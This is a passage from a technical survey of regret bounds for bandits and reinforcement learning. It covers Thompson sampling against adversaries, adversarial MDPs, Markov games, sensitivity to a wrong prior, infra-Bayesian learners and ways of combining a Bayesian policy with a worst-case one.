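The original information ratio, which measures information about the best action, does not work here. Suppose there are ten actions. Action 1 earns almost nothing, but its exact payoff gives the number of the best action for the current context. If that action is equally likely to be any of the other nine and earns 1, playing action 1 adds about 1 to the regret and gains ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of information, so the ratio is only about 0.46. But the next context has a different best action, so the learner can play action 1 in every round, keeping the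 ratio low while regret grows in proportion to T.

Neu and colleagues instead divide the squared expected regret by the information gained about λ, and call the result the lifted information ratio. The parameter stays the same, so the total information gain is at most its entropy H(λ). The same three steps as before then give

Bayesian regret ≤ √(ρ · T · H(λ))

where ρ is an upper limit on the lifted ratio. In the example, if the best actions in different contexts are unrelated, λ must contain a separate entry for each context. Its entropy is then large, and so is the bound.

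For N actions, Neu and colleagues prove that ρ is at most 2N. If λ has M possible values, the regret is therefore at most

√(2NT · ln M)

With 10 actions, 1,000 possible parameters and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 1,175, however many contexts there are. If mean payoffs are linear in d known features, ρ is at most d/2, and with five features the bound falls to about 416. A continuous parameter can have infinite entropy, but a similar bound holds if a small change in λ changes the log-probabilities of the payoffs only slightly.

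The proof relies on the posterior-sampling identity, so the context must contain no information about λ beyond what is in the history. Of the four criteria, the result bounds uninformed-adversary regret, here extended to adversaries that react to the history.

### When the context reveals the parameter

An example adapted from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) shows that this condition is necessary. It has 10,000 equally likely parameters, 10,000 contexts, 10,000 rounds and two actions. In every round, action 1 pays 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Action 2 pays 1 if the context's number matches the parameter's, and 0 otherwise.

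An adversary that knows λ can show the matching context every round. The learner then plays action 2 only if it draws the true parameter, which has probability 1/10,000. Until then, it plays action 1, learns nothing and loses 1/2 per round. Its expected regret is about 3,160 for every parameter, so its Bayesian sup regret is at least that large. The bound for an uninformed adversary is 607. If such an adversary shows context 1 every round, the average regret is about 0.6.

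The informed adversary's first choice reveals λ, because the context has the same number as the parameter. Like the grid defender, the learner misses this evidence because it computes its posterior as if the adversary's choices were uninformative.

### Feel-good Thompson sampling

Zhang's original example has a single context and shows that plain Thompson sampling can have regret proportional to T when there are as many models as rounds. The remedy is to give extra weight to parameters that promise high payoffs. After each round, feel-good Thompson sampling multiplies the weight of every parameter λ by

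exp(−η · (f(λ, x, a) − r)² + κ · max_b f(λ, x, b))

where a is the action played and r its payoff. The squared error lowers the weight of parameters that predict badly. The term with κ raises the weight of parameters under which the best action would have earned a lot in that context, whether or not the learner played it. (The algorithm caps this best payoff, at 1 in the bound below.)

To see why this helps, let λ′ be the learner's draw and a the action it plays. The regret in a round is

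[f(λ′, x, a) − f(λ, x, a)] − [max_b f(λ′, x, b) − max_b f(λ, x, b)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the draw overestimates the payoff of the action played. Observations correct this error, as they do for optimistic draws in matrix games. The second bracket compares the best payoff under the draw with the true best payoff. It averages zero under a correct prior, so Bayesian regret needs no extra term. But for a particular λ, the best payoff under the draw may be too low in every round, and the optimistic term corrects this.

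With a uniform prior over M parameters that include the true one, Zhang proves that

regret ≤ 4√((N + 2) · T · ln M)

for each true parameter and every way of choosing contexts from the history. This includes contexts chosen by an adversary that knows λ, so it is a bound on worst-case regret and therefore on all four criteria.

In the example with 10,000 parameters, the bound is about 2,430. This is four times the bound for plain Thompson sampling against an uninformed adversary, but less than the 3,160 that plain Thompson sampling loses to an informed one. The theorem uses κ ≈ 0.0076. The true parameter predicts a best reward of 1 in its matching context and the others predict 1/2, so its log-weight grows by κ/2 per round relative to theirs. Even if the learner never tried action 2, the true parameter would have as much weight as all the others together after about 2,430 rounds.

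The optimistic term also improves the known worst-case bounds for payoffs that are linear in d features. Zhang's bound grows as d√T, up to logarithmic factors, while earlier bounds for plain Thompson sampling grew as d^(3/2) · √T. The modified posterior usually has no simple formula, so the learner must sample from it approximately. Zhang does this in a simulation with 100 features, where the optimistic term reduces regret.

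### Actions that change the state

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a contextual bandit, the learner's action affects the next context. The learner plays T episodes of L steps each. At each step it is in one of S states, chooses one of N actions, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of these moves are the dynamics, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Without an adversary, the learner can use the version of Thompson sampling that Osband and colleagues studied, with one draw per episode. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that its Bayesian regret is of order √(S · N · L³ · T), up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. The bound holds for every prior, including priors that link rewards and dynamics, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate for all priors.

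If the adversary controls the rewards but not the dynamics, regret of order √T is still possible. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, cite a worst-case bound of order L · S · √(NT) against the best fixed policy, for a learner that sees rewards only along its own path. If the adversary also controls the dynamics, they cite a lower bound of order

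min(T, √(2^L · T))

For episodes of 20 steps, this grows in proportion to T for about the first million episodes.

A combination lock shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are two actions and 20 steps, and only one secret sequence of 20 actions opens the lock and earns a reward of 1. After the first step, the learner is in one of two states, depending on whether every action so far was correct. With fixed dynamics, the learner can try every reachable combination of step, state and action in fewer than 80 episodes and so learn the sequence.

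The adversary can now swap the names of the two states at random, separately for each step and episode. The states the learner sees are then fair coin flips, whatever it plays. Each episode therefore tests only one of about a million sequences, and finding the right one takes about half a million episodes on average. A fixed policy that plays the secret sequence earns 1 in every episode.

Learning is therefore possible, but it takes too long. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret over T episodes is of order √((SN)^L · T), up to logarithmic factors, with S states at each step, N actions and L steps per episode. It also proves a matching lower bound. The benchmark includes policies that remember the whole episode, because an early state may reveal which dynamics the adversary has chosen. With two states, two actions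 and 20 steps, (SN)^L is about 1.1 trillion, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first trillion episodes.

### Between fixed and adversarial dynamics

One way to make the problem easier is to limit how much the adversary can change the dynamics. Jin and colleagues let C be the amount by which the dynamics differ from some fixed dynamics, summed over all steps and episodes. Their algorithm has regret of order √T + C, ignoring other factors, for any sequence of rewards, and it does not need to know C in advance. This bound is useful if changes are small or rare, but a large change at the same step of every episode makes C, and therefore the bound, proportional to T.

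Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, cover that case. They let the adversary control the dynamics completely at k fixed steps, such as a vulnerable router in a network, while the other steps keep their unknown dynamics. The exponential part of their bound is of order

L · S^k · √(S · N^(k+1) · T)

The regret bound depends exponentially on k and not on the length of the episode. It requires the learner to know which steps are vulnerable. Otherwise, the bound gains a term that grows as T^(2/3).

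More feedback removes the exponential factor altogether. Suppose the learner sees the complete dynamics and rewards after each episode. It can then calculate what every policy would have earned and run Hedge with policies as actions. There are N^(SL) deterministic policies that depend only on the step and the state, and the total reward per episode is at most L, so the Hedge bound becomes

L · √(T · S · L · ln N / 2)

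For the lock, whose total reward per episode is at most 1, the leading factor L disappears and the regret over 10,000 episodes is at most about 372. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the general bound has the best possible order. They also show that the exponential factor disappears when the learner sees the full dynamics but only the rewards along its own path. However, Hedge would need about a trillion weights even for the lock, and earlier work proved that achieving low regret against adversarial dynamics is computationally hard even with full information.

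### Fixed dynamics and adversarial rewards

When the dynamics are fixed, the learner can learn them without assuming anything about the rewards. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) adapts Xu and Zeevi's method of choosing a worst-case belief each round. The new algorithm keeps the probabilities of which policy is best and also those for the dynamics, but it discards everything the belief implied about the rewards.

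Let Π be the number of policies and P the number of possible dynamics. If every mixture of allowed reward functions is also allowed, then

regret ≤ ln(Π · P)/η + T · D(η)

The decision-estimation coefficient D(η) is the learner's regret in one round minus 1/η times the information gained, when the learner chooses its probabilities optimally against the worst model. If D(η) is at most Cη for some constant C, the best choice of η gives regret of at most 2√(C · T · ln(Π · P)).

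D(η) is the same whether the rewards are random or adversarial. Adversarial rewards add difficulty only through the logarithm, where the number of policies replaces the number of reward functions. This logarithm can still be large. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, there are 5^1000 policies, so ln Π is about 1,609. If the learner sees the whole reward function after each episode, Liu and colleagues replace the contribution of Π with a term of at most 2L√(T ln N), which does not depend on the number of states. For a class of problems with low-rank dynamics, they improve the best known rate from T^(2/3) to √T under both kinds of feedback.

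A learner can also estimate only the values of policies instead of the full dynamics. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) gives the first sublinear regret bounds for this approach in several general classes of dynamics when rewards are linear in known features and the learner sees only the rewards it receives. The bounds range from order T^(3/4) to T^(13/15), depending on the structure of the problem. For T = 10,000 episodes, these powers are 1,000 and about 2,930, compared with 100 for √T, ignoring other factors.

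In both papers, the adversary fixes the dynamics at the start and then chooses each episode's rewards as any function of the history. The bounds hold for every allowed choice of dynamics, so the adversary may know the dynamics when it sets the rewards. The algorithms must solve a difficult optimisation problem in each round, and Liu and colleagues leave efficient versions of the method to future work.

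### Opponents in Markov games

A Markov game has two players whose actions together determine the rewards and the next state. Qiu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL*, study a learner that sees the states and the opponent's actions but not the opponent's policy. The dynamics are fixed and unknown, and the benchmark is the equilibrium value. In each episode, the learner does the following:

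1. Give each model a weight equal to its prior probability, times the square root of the likelihood of the observed moves, times exp(γV), where V is the model's equilibrium value.
2. Draw a model with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Calculate an equilibrium of the drawn model and play the learner's part of it.

The factor exp(γV) has the same purpose as Zhang's optimistic term. It can apply in full from the first episode because V doesn't depend on a context that the learner has yet to see. With M possible models and a uniform prior, the expected regret is at most

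4√(d · L · T · ln M)

once T is large enough, where d measures how hard the game is to explore. The bound holds for each true model and every sequence of opponent policies, so the opponent may know the dynamics.

*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) omits the optimistic factor. Each player draws a model from its posterior and plays an equilibrium of that model. The regret is of order L · S · √(N · m · L · T), up to logarithmic factors, when the players have N and m actions. Such a bound cannot hold against an opponent that knows the payoffs, because plain posterior sampling has linear regret in the matrix game with the hidden payoff r, which is a Markov game with one state and one step.

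When the opponent changes its policy, the dynamics the learner faces also change. Qiu and colleagues avoid the exponential lower bound partly because the learner sees the opponent's actions. The rule that determines the next state from both players' actions stays fixed, so the learner can estimate it.

The benchmark is also weaker. In a version of the lock where the opponent chooses the correct action at each step, the learner can guarantee success only with probability 1/2^20, which is the equilibrium value. A learner that never opens the lock therefore has almost no regret against this benchmark, even if the opponent uses the same sequence in every episode and a fixed policy would always succeed.

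### What the guarantees require

| Guarantee | Adversary chooses | May it know the fixed part? | What the learner sees | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neu and colleagues | Contexts | No | Context before acting, own payoff | Best action for each context |
| Zhang | Contexts | Yes | Context before acting, own payoff | Best action for each context |
| Liu and colleagues | Rewards | Yes | States and rewards on its own path | Best fixed policy |
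| Qiu and colleagues | Opponent's policy | Yes | States and both players' actions | Equilibrium value |

In the table, only the guarantee for plain Thompson sampling requires that the adversary not know λ. The other methods replace the ordinary posterior with an optimistic one or a worst-case belief, so they do not need the posterior-sampling identity.

In all four, the learner can separate the adversary's influence from the fixed part of the environment. It sees the context or the opponent's action directly, and adversarial rewards do not change which state follows an action. In the lock with swapped names, the learner cannot tell whether its own action or the adversary's choice produced a new state.

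The timing of feedback also matters. If the grid defender saw each day's costs in the morning instead of the evening, it would face a contextual bandit. Suppose each of the 11 attack rates has 100 possible values, and the defender replaces each reward with a coin flip that has the same mean. Neu and colleagues' regret bound over 10,000 days is then about 3,340, however fast the costs change, as long as they are set without knowledge of the rates. Zhang's bound also covers an adversary that knows the rates, but it is about 10,270, which is more than the total reward available.

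## What does a wrong prior cost, and what does protection against it cost?

Bayesian regret bounds for Thompson sampling limit regret averaged over the learner's prior, so a learner can satisfy them and still do badly in an environment with low prior probability. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies how large the regret can be in such environments, for two actions and two possible models under bandit feedback.

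### The same prior, right and wrong

Suppose action 1 succeeds half the time, and the learner knows this. Action 2 succeeds either 46.5% or 53.5% of the time, and the prior assigns probability 0.99 to 46.5%. The game lasts 10,000 rounds.

If the lower figure is true, Thompson sampling tries action 2 in about 1% of rounds and its total regret is about 3. If the higher figure is true, it still starts by playing action 2 only 1% of the time. At that rate it collects about 100 observations of action 2 over the whole game, which are too few to overturn odds of 99 to 1 reliably. Action 1 gives no evidence either way, because it succeeds half the time under both models. The regret is then about 300, when never playing action 2 would give 350. (Both regret figures treat the posterior as a continuous random process.)

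Liu and Li prove that, in general, if p is the prior probability of the true model, the worst regret grows as √(T/p) when p is small and as √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. In the example, these rates are 1,000 and 10. Games like the one in the example give lower bounds with the same growth rates, but the proven constants are far apart, so the theorem establishes only the growth rates. For p = 0.01, the lower bound is about 4 and the upper bound exceeds a million.

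The upper bound relies on a property of Bayes' rule: when the learner's model set contains the truth, the inverse of the true model's posterior probability stays the same on average from round to round. The chance that this probability ever falls to a tenth of its starting value p is therefore at most 1/10. The proof splits the rounds at the point where the probability has either risen by half or fallen to some low level B. If the two actions' rewards differ by Δ, the regret before that point is at most about 1/(BΔ), and the risk of falling to B adds at most (B/p) · ΔT. With the best choice of B, both terms are about √(T/p).

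A small prior probability on the true model is not always harmful. With ten actions and a uniform prior over 100 possible success rates for each, every combination of rates has probability 10^(−20), yet Thompson sampling can do well because many similar combinations recommend the same action. Liu and Li's general lower bounds allow models that are not related in this way. Their analysis also requires the true model to have nonzero prior probability. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes Thompson sampling's behaviour as poorly understood when that condition fails.

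### When the favoured action reveals the mistake

A wrong prior costs less if playing the favoured action shows that it is worse than expected. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, study this case, using chemotherapy dosing as their example. The prior gives probability 1 − ε to the wrong action and divides ε equally among the other N − 1. The learner plays until it can identify the best action with error probability δ, and it never plays an action less often than one it considers less likely to be best. For some problem with a payoff gap of Δ, its regret by then is at least

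[(1 − δ) · L + 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) − 1] / (4 ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ))), where L = ln((1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε)

With eight doses, a prior probability of 0.8 on the wrong dose, Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 6.0, equivalent to 30 treatments at a dose that is worse by 0.2. The wrong prior adds only 2.0 of this, because even with a uniform prior the learner must become 99% sure, and the bound is about 4.0. Raising the prior probability on the wrong dose from 0.8 to 0.9999 increases the bound to 10.8, since the prior enters the formula through a logarithm.

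In a simulation with 11 scored treatment cycles, Shufaro and colleagues found that a moderately wrong prior could still help. Thompson sampling's regret was 3.07 without the dosing model and 1.66 with a prior based on it. When they fitted the model to unrepresentative patients, regret rose to at most 1.83.

A learner can also use a wider prior. For Gaussian rewards that are linear in d features, *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) bounds Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret by a one-off exploration term plus a term of order d√T, up to logarithms. With five features and 10,000 rounds, increasing the prior variance from 1 to 100 raises the first term from about 11 to 112, while the second stays near 500, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound applies to regret averaged over the wide prior, so it does not limit the regret for every individual parameter.

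When the prior comes from old data, the learner can set a margin for error. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each action's mean may have changed by less than a known amount. If an action averaged 0.4 in the old data and the margin is 0.2, its current mean is below 0.6, so the learner needs less exploration to reject it in favour of an action with a mean of 0.7. If the margin is slightly too small, regret can still grow logarithmically, but with a worse constant, and the guarantee is lost if the error is larger.

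### Two ways to trust a prior partly

In 1952 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise between average and worst-case performance. Applied to regret, their criterion selects the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret among those whose worst-case regret does not exceed a set cap. Γ-minimax, the robust Bayes criterion, instead guards against the worst prior in a chosen set.

Suppose exactly one of two actions will give a reward of 1, and the prior probability that it is action 1 is 0.9. Always playing action 1 has a Bayesian regret of 0.1 and a worst-case regret of 1. If worst-case regret is capped at 0.7, the Hodges–Lehmann rule plays action 1 with probability 0.7, and its Bayesian regret is 0.34. Under Γ-minimax, a learner who believes only that the prior probability of action 1 lies between 0.6 and 0.95 still always plays action 1, but if the range is 0.4 to 0.95, the learner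 plays each action with probability 0.5.

The compromise is more gradual over many rounds. In the table's example, the full-information game has two actions and 10,000 rounds, and the prior probability that action 1 will be best is 0.99. The best policies play like the matching learner in the two-expert game, but give action 1 a head start in points. For each head start, the table gives the largest regret when action 1 is best and when action 2 is best.

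| Head start | Regret if action 1 is best | Regret if action 2 is best | Average under the prior | Highest probability of action 2 in the set of priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 0.3 | 233 | 2.7 | 1% |
| 147 | 3.1 | 150 | 4.6 | 7% |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 18% |
| 35 | 25 | 60 | 25 | 36% |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

A Hodges–Lehmann learner that caps worst-case regret at 100 uses a head start of 90. Compared with trusting the prior fully, this raises average regret from 2.7 to 10.9 and lowers worst-case regret from 233 to 100. A Γ-minimax learner uses the same head start if its range of priors gives action 2 a probability of up to 18%. Both criteria select from the same list of policies, so the choice between them depends on whether it is easier to set a limit on regret or a range for the prior.

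### Averaging over some hypotheses but not others

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators began developing in 2020, combines averages and worst cases within one set of beliefs. The learner averages over the hypotheses to which it assigns probabilities, and uses the worst case for those where it has no basis for a probability, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. A single hypothesis can also be a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The learner chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed average reward.

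This differs from minimising worst-case regret. Suppose action 1 succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and action 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian choice is action 2, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.4 per round, but its regret is 0.3 per round if the true rates are 0.7 and 0.4. Playing action 2 with probability 5/8 would limit regret to about 0.19 per round but would lower the guaranteed reward.

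Infra-Bayesian learners also update differently. Bayes' rule discards outcomes that did not happen, while the infra-Bayesian rule keeps the reward the learner's plan would have earned in them, as a constant added to each distribution's value. Suppose an observation rules out a branch that had probability 1/2 under two distributions, and the plan would have earned 1 there under the first and 0 under the second. The first distribution's value then includes an extra 0.5 in later comparisons. This keeps the learner's later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start. With only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

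### The trap experiment

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, compared an infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian ones. In each simulated world, one action succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the action with the higher success rate also sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets correspond to 100 rounds and a 1% chance of that loss per play of the action.

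All the agents averaged over which action had the higher success rate. The two Bayesian agents, one greedy and one using Thompson sampling, also had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over safe and risky worlds. The table shows regret relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
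|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65.0% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

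With the wrong prior, both Bayesian agents kept playing the trap. Only a catastrophe can prove that a world is risky, and there is a 37% chance that 100 plays will pass without one. Thompson sampling rarely draws a risky world from such a prior, so its exploration helped little.

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most of these losses without a prior probability of risk. But when almost every world was safe, it played the worse action nearly all the time and had almost the largest possible regret, 40. It never gathers evidence that the other action is safe, and even if it did, its worst case would still include the trap.

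The experiment tests only one wrong prior, which is very overconfident. If r is the probability of a risky world, the action with the higher success rate has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10r, and the other has 0.3. A greedy Bayesian agent that knows which action is which therefore avoids the trap whenever r is above 4%. A moderately cautious prior would have given similar protection in the risky worlds and caused a similar loss in the safe ones.

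### Regret bounds with a weaker benchmark

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds still grow linearly with T. Other work obtains sublinear bounds for learners with credal sets by changing the benchmark. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, compares the learner with someone who knows the true credal set for each action but not which distribution the adversary will choose from it. If v(a) is the lowest average reward in action a's true set, the regret is

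T · max_a v(a) − the learner's expected reward

In the trap experiment, the choice of hypotheses determines whether the learner has to discover that the world is safe. If the true hypothesis is a set that allows both safe and risky worlds, the benchmark is 0.3 per round, and an agent that always avoids the trap has zero regret even in a safe world. If "safe" is also a separate hypothesis, the benchmark in a safe world is 0.7, so a learner with sublinear regret eventually has to test the dangerous action. If that action is a trap, the learner would lose 960 on average over a hundred tests.

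Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the credal sets have a suitable linear structure. They also prove a √T rate for problems with states, where the adversary may choose each transition from an unknown set. These guarantees hold whichever hypothesis in the class is true, so they do not depend on a prior. Appel and Kosoy do not provide efficient algorithms.

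Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret for a special linear case. A simpler version, with regret of order T^(2/3) before accounting for computation, shows the idea:

1. For each action, keep a set of average outcomes that the adversary seems able to produce.
2. If an action has no such outcomes yet, play it. Otherwise play the action whose worst outcome in its set is best.
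3. Repeat that action for about T^(2/3) rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the current set, enlarge the set to include it.

The learner is optimistic about which outcomes the adversary can produce until it sees them, and pessimistic about those already in its set. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the linear case are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have efficient algorithms.

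### Running two learners under Hedge

A learner can also run a Bayesian policy and a worst-case policy side by side and use Hedge to choose between them. Under full information, both policies can update every round, whichever one Hedge follows. Hedge treats the policies as two actions, and its total payoff over 10,000 rounds is at most 59 below that of the better policy. If the worst-case policy is itself Hedge over ten actions, with static regret of at most 107, the combination has static regret of at most 59 + 107 = 166 on every payoff sequence.

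An added regret of 59 is large if the Bayesian policy has a good prior and would have almost no regret alone. The Prod algorithm can reduce the added regret by favouring the Bayesian policy. It keeps that policy's weight fixed at 1 − η and starts the worst-case policy at weight η. Let x_t be the worst-case policy's expected reward in round t minus the Bayesian policy's. After each round, Prod multiplies the worst-case policy's weight by 1 + ηx_t, and it follows each policy with probability proportional to its weight.

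*Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) gives a proof for any number of policies. In the case of two, let G_B and G_W be the total expected rewards of the Bayesian and worst-case policies, and let G be the total expected reward of their combination.

1. If the combination follows the worst-case policy with probability q_t, the total weight grows by a factor of 1 + ηq_t x_t in round t. Because ln(1 + z) ≤ z, the logarithm of the final total weight is at most η(G − G_B).
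2. The total weight is never below 1 − η. Therefore G_B − G ≤ ln(1/(1 − η))/η, which is about 1 when η is small.
3. The total weight is also at least the worst-case policy's own weight. Because ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for z above −1/2, it follows that G_W − G ≤ ln(1/η)/η + ηT.

With 10,000 rounds and η = 0.022, the combination earns at most about 1 less than the Bayesian policy and at most about 390 less than the worst-case policy. If the worst-case policy is Hedge over ten actions, the combination's static regret is at most about 500. Koolen's optimal trade-off reduces the 390 to about 195 while keeping the bound of 1 against the Bayesian policy.

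*Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) points out that the user must decide in advance which policy to favour. The combination's regret can grow as √T even if the other policy turns out to have very low regret. *Impossible Tuning Made Possible* (2021) obtains a similar pair of guarantees without a learning rate to tune, but with a logarithmic term in place of the constant. The user must still favour one policy in advance.

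### Why bandit feedback makes this harder

Under bandit feedback, the combination cannot observe what the other policy would have earned, and that policy may also lack enough data to improve. Suppose the worst-case policy is Exp3 with ten actions, and it controls only 1% of 10,000 rounds. Its regret bound for those 100 rounds is 68, or 0.68 per round, compared with 0.068 per round if it controlled all 10,000. It may therefore look bad because it has had too few rounds to learn.

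Better weights cannot remove this difficulty. Lattimore's lower bound implies that any algorithm guaranteeing constant regret against one of two fixed actions must have regret proportional to T against the other. The problem includes the case where two policies each always play a different fixed action, so no general method can keep both Prod guarantees.

*Causal Bandits* (2024) finds the same kind of trade-off when the learner tries to exploit structure in the environment. After each action, the learner observes a variable with k possible values. In benign environments, this variable accounts for the action's whole effect on the reward, and the learner can use it to reduce regret. But with N actions and T rounds, the product of the learner's regret bounds for benign and arbitrary environments must be at least of order NT. For N = 1,000, k = 10 and T = 1,000,000, reducing the benign bound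 from about 32,000 to 3,200 raises the worst-case bound to about 320,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) uses a Bayesian method to choose among K bandit learners. If one of the learners always plays the best action, the method's Bayesian regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The analysis assumes that the method's prior is correct, so this bound does not cover a wrong prior.

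### A betting game without the trade-off

*Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (Agrawal and Ramdas, 2026) shows that in some problems a learner can have both kinds of guarantee while giving up almost nothing. Observations lie between 0 and 1, and a forecaster claims that each has a certain mean, given the past. A bettor who doubts this repeatedly stakes part of its wealth on the observations being higher or lower than the claimed mean. Regret is the logarithm of the final wealth from the best constant bet minus the logarithm of the bettor's final wealth.

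The bettor can divide its starting wealth among many constant bets according to a prior. A uniform prior guarantees regret of at most ln(n + 1) + 1 after n observations on every sequence, or 10.2 for n = 10,000. Putting more weight on small bets lowers regret to order ln ln n when the forecaster is right. An earlier prior of this kind excluded some large bets and could have linear regret on other sequences. Agrawal and Ramdas use a prior that includes every allowed bet and still gives extra weight to small ones. Its regret is at most of order ln n on every sequence and of order ln ln n when the forecaster is right.

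A simpler method is to split the initial wealth equally between the two older strategies. The bettor always has at least half the wealth that either strategy would have produced alone, so its regret exceeds the smaller of their regrets by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

This works because the bettor can follow both strategies at once and its regret depends on the logarithm of its total wealth. With ordinary bounded rewards, the learner must choose one action each round, and the losses from wrong choices add up. If one policy earns 1 in each of 10,000 rounds and the other earns 0, following each with probability 1/2 loses 5,000 points on average. In the betting game, an equal split adds at most 0.69 to the regret over the whole game. The bettor must also know how both strategies would have done, and bandit feedback does not reveal this. Even in betting, the guarantee for every sequence depends on bounded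 observations. Agrawal and Ramdas find that with unbounded data, splitting the wealth still combines the strategies' strengths, but worst-case regret has no limit.
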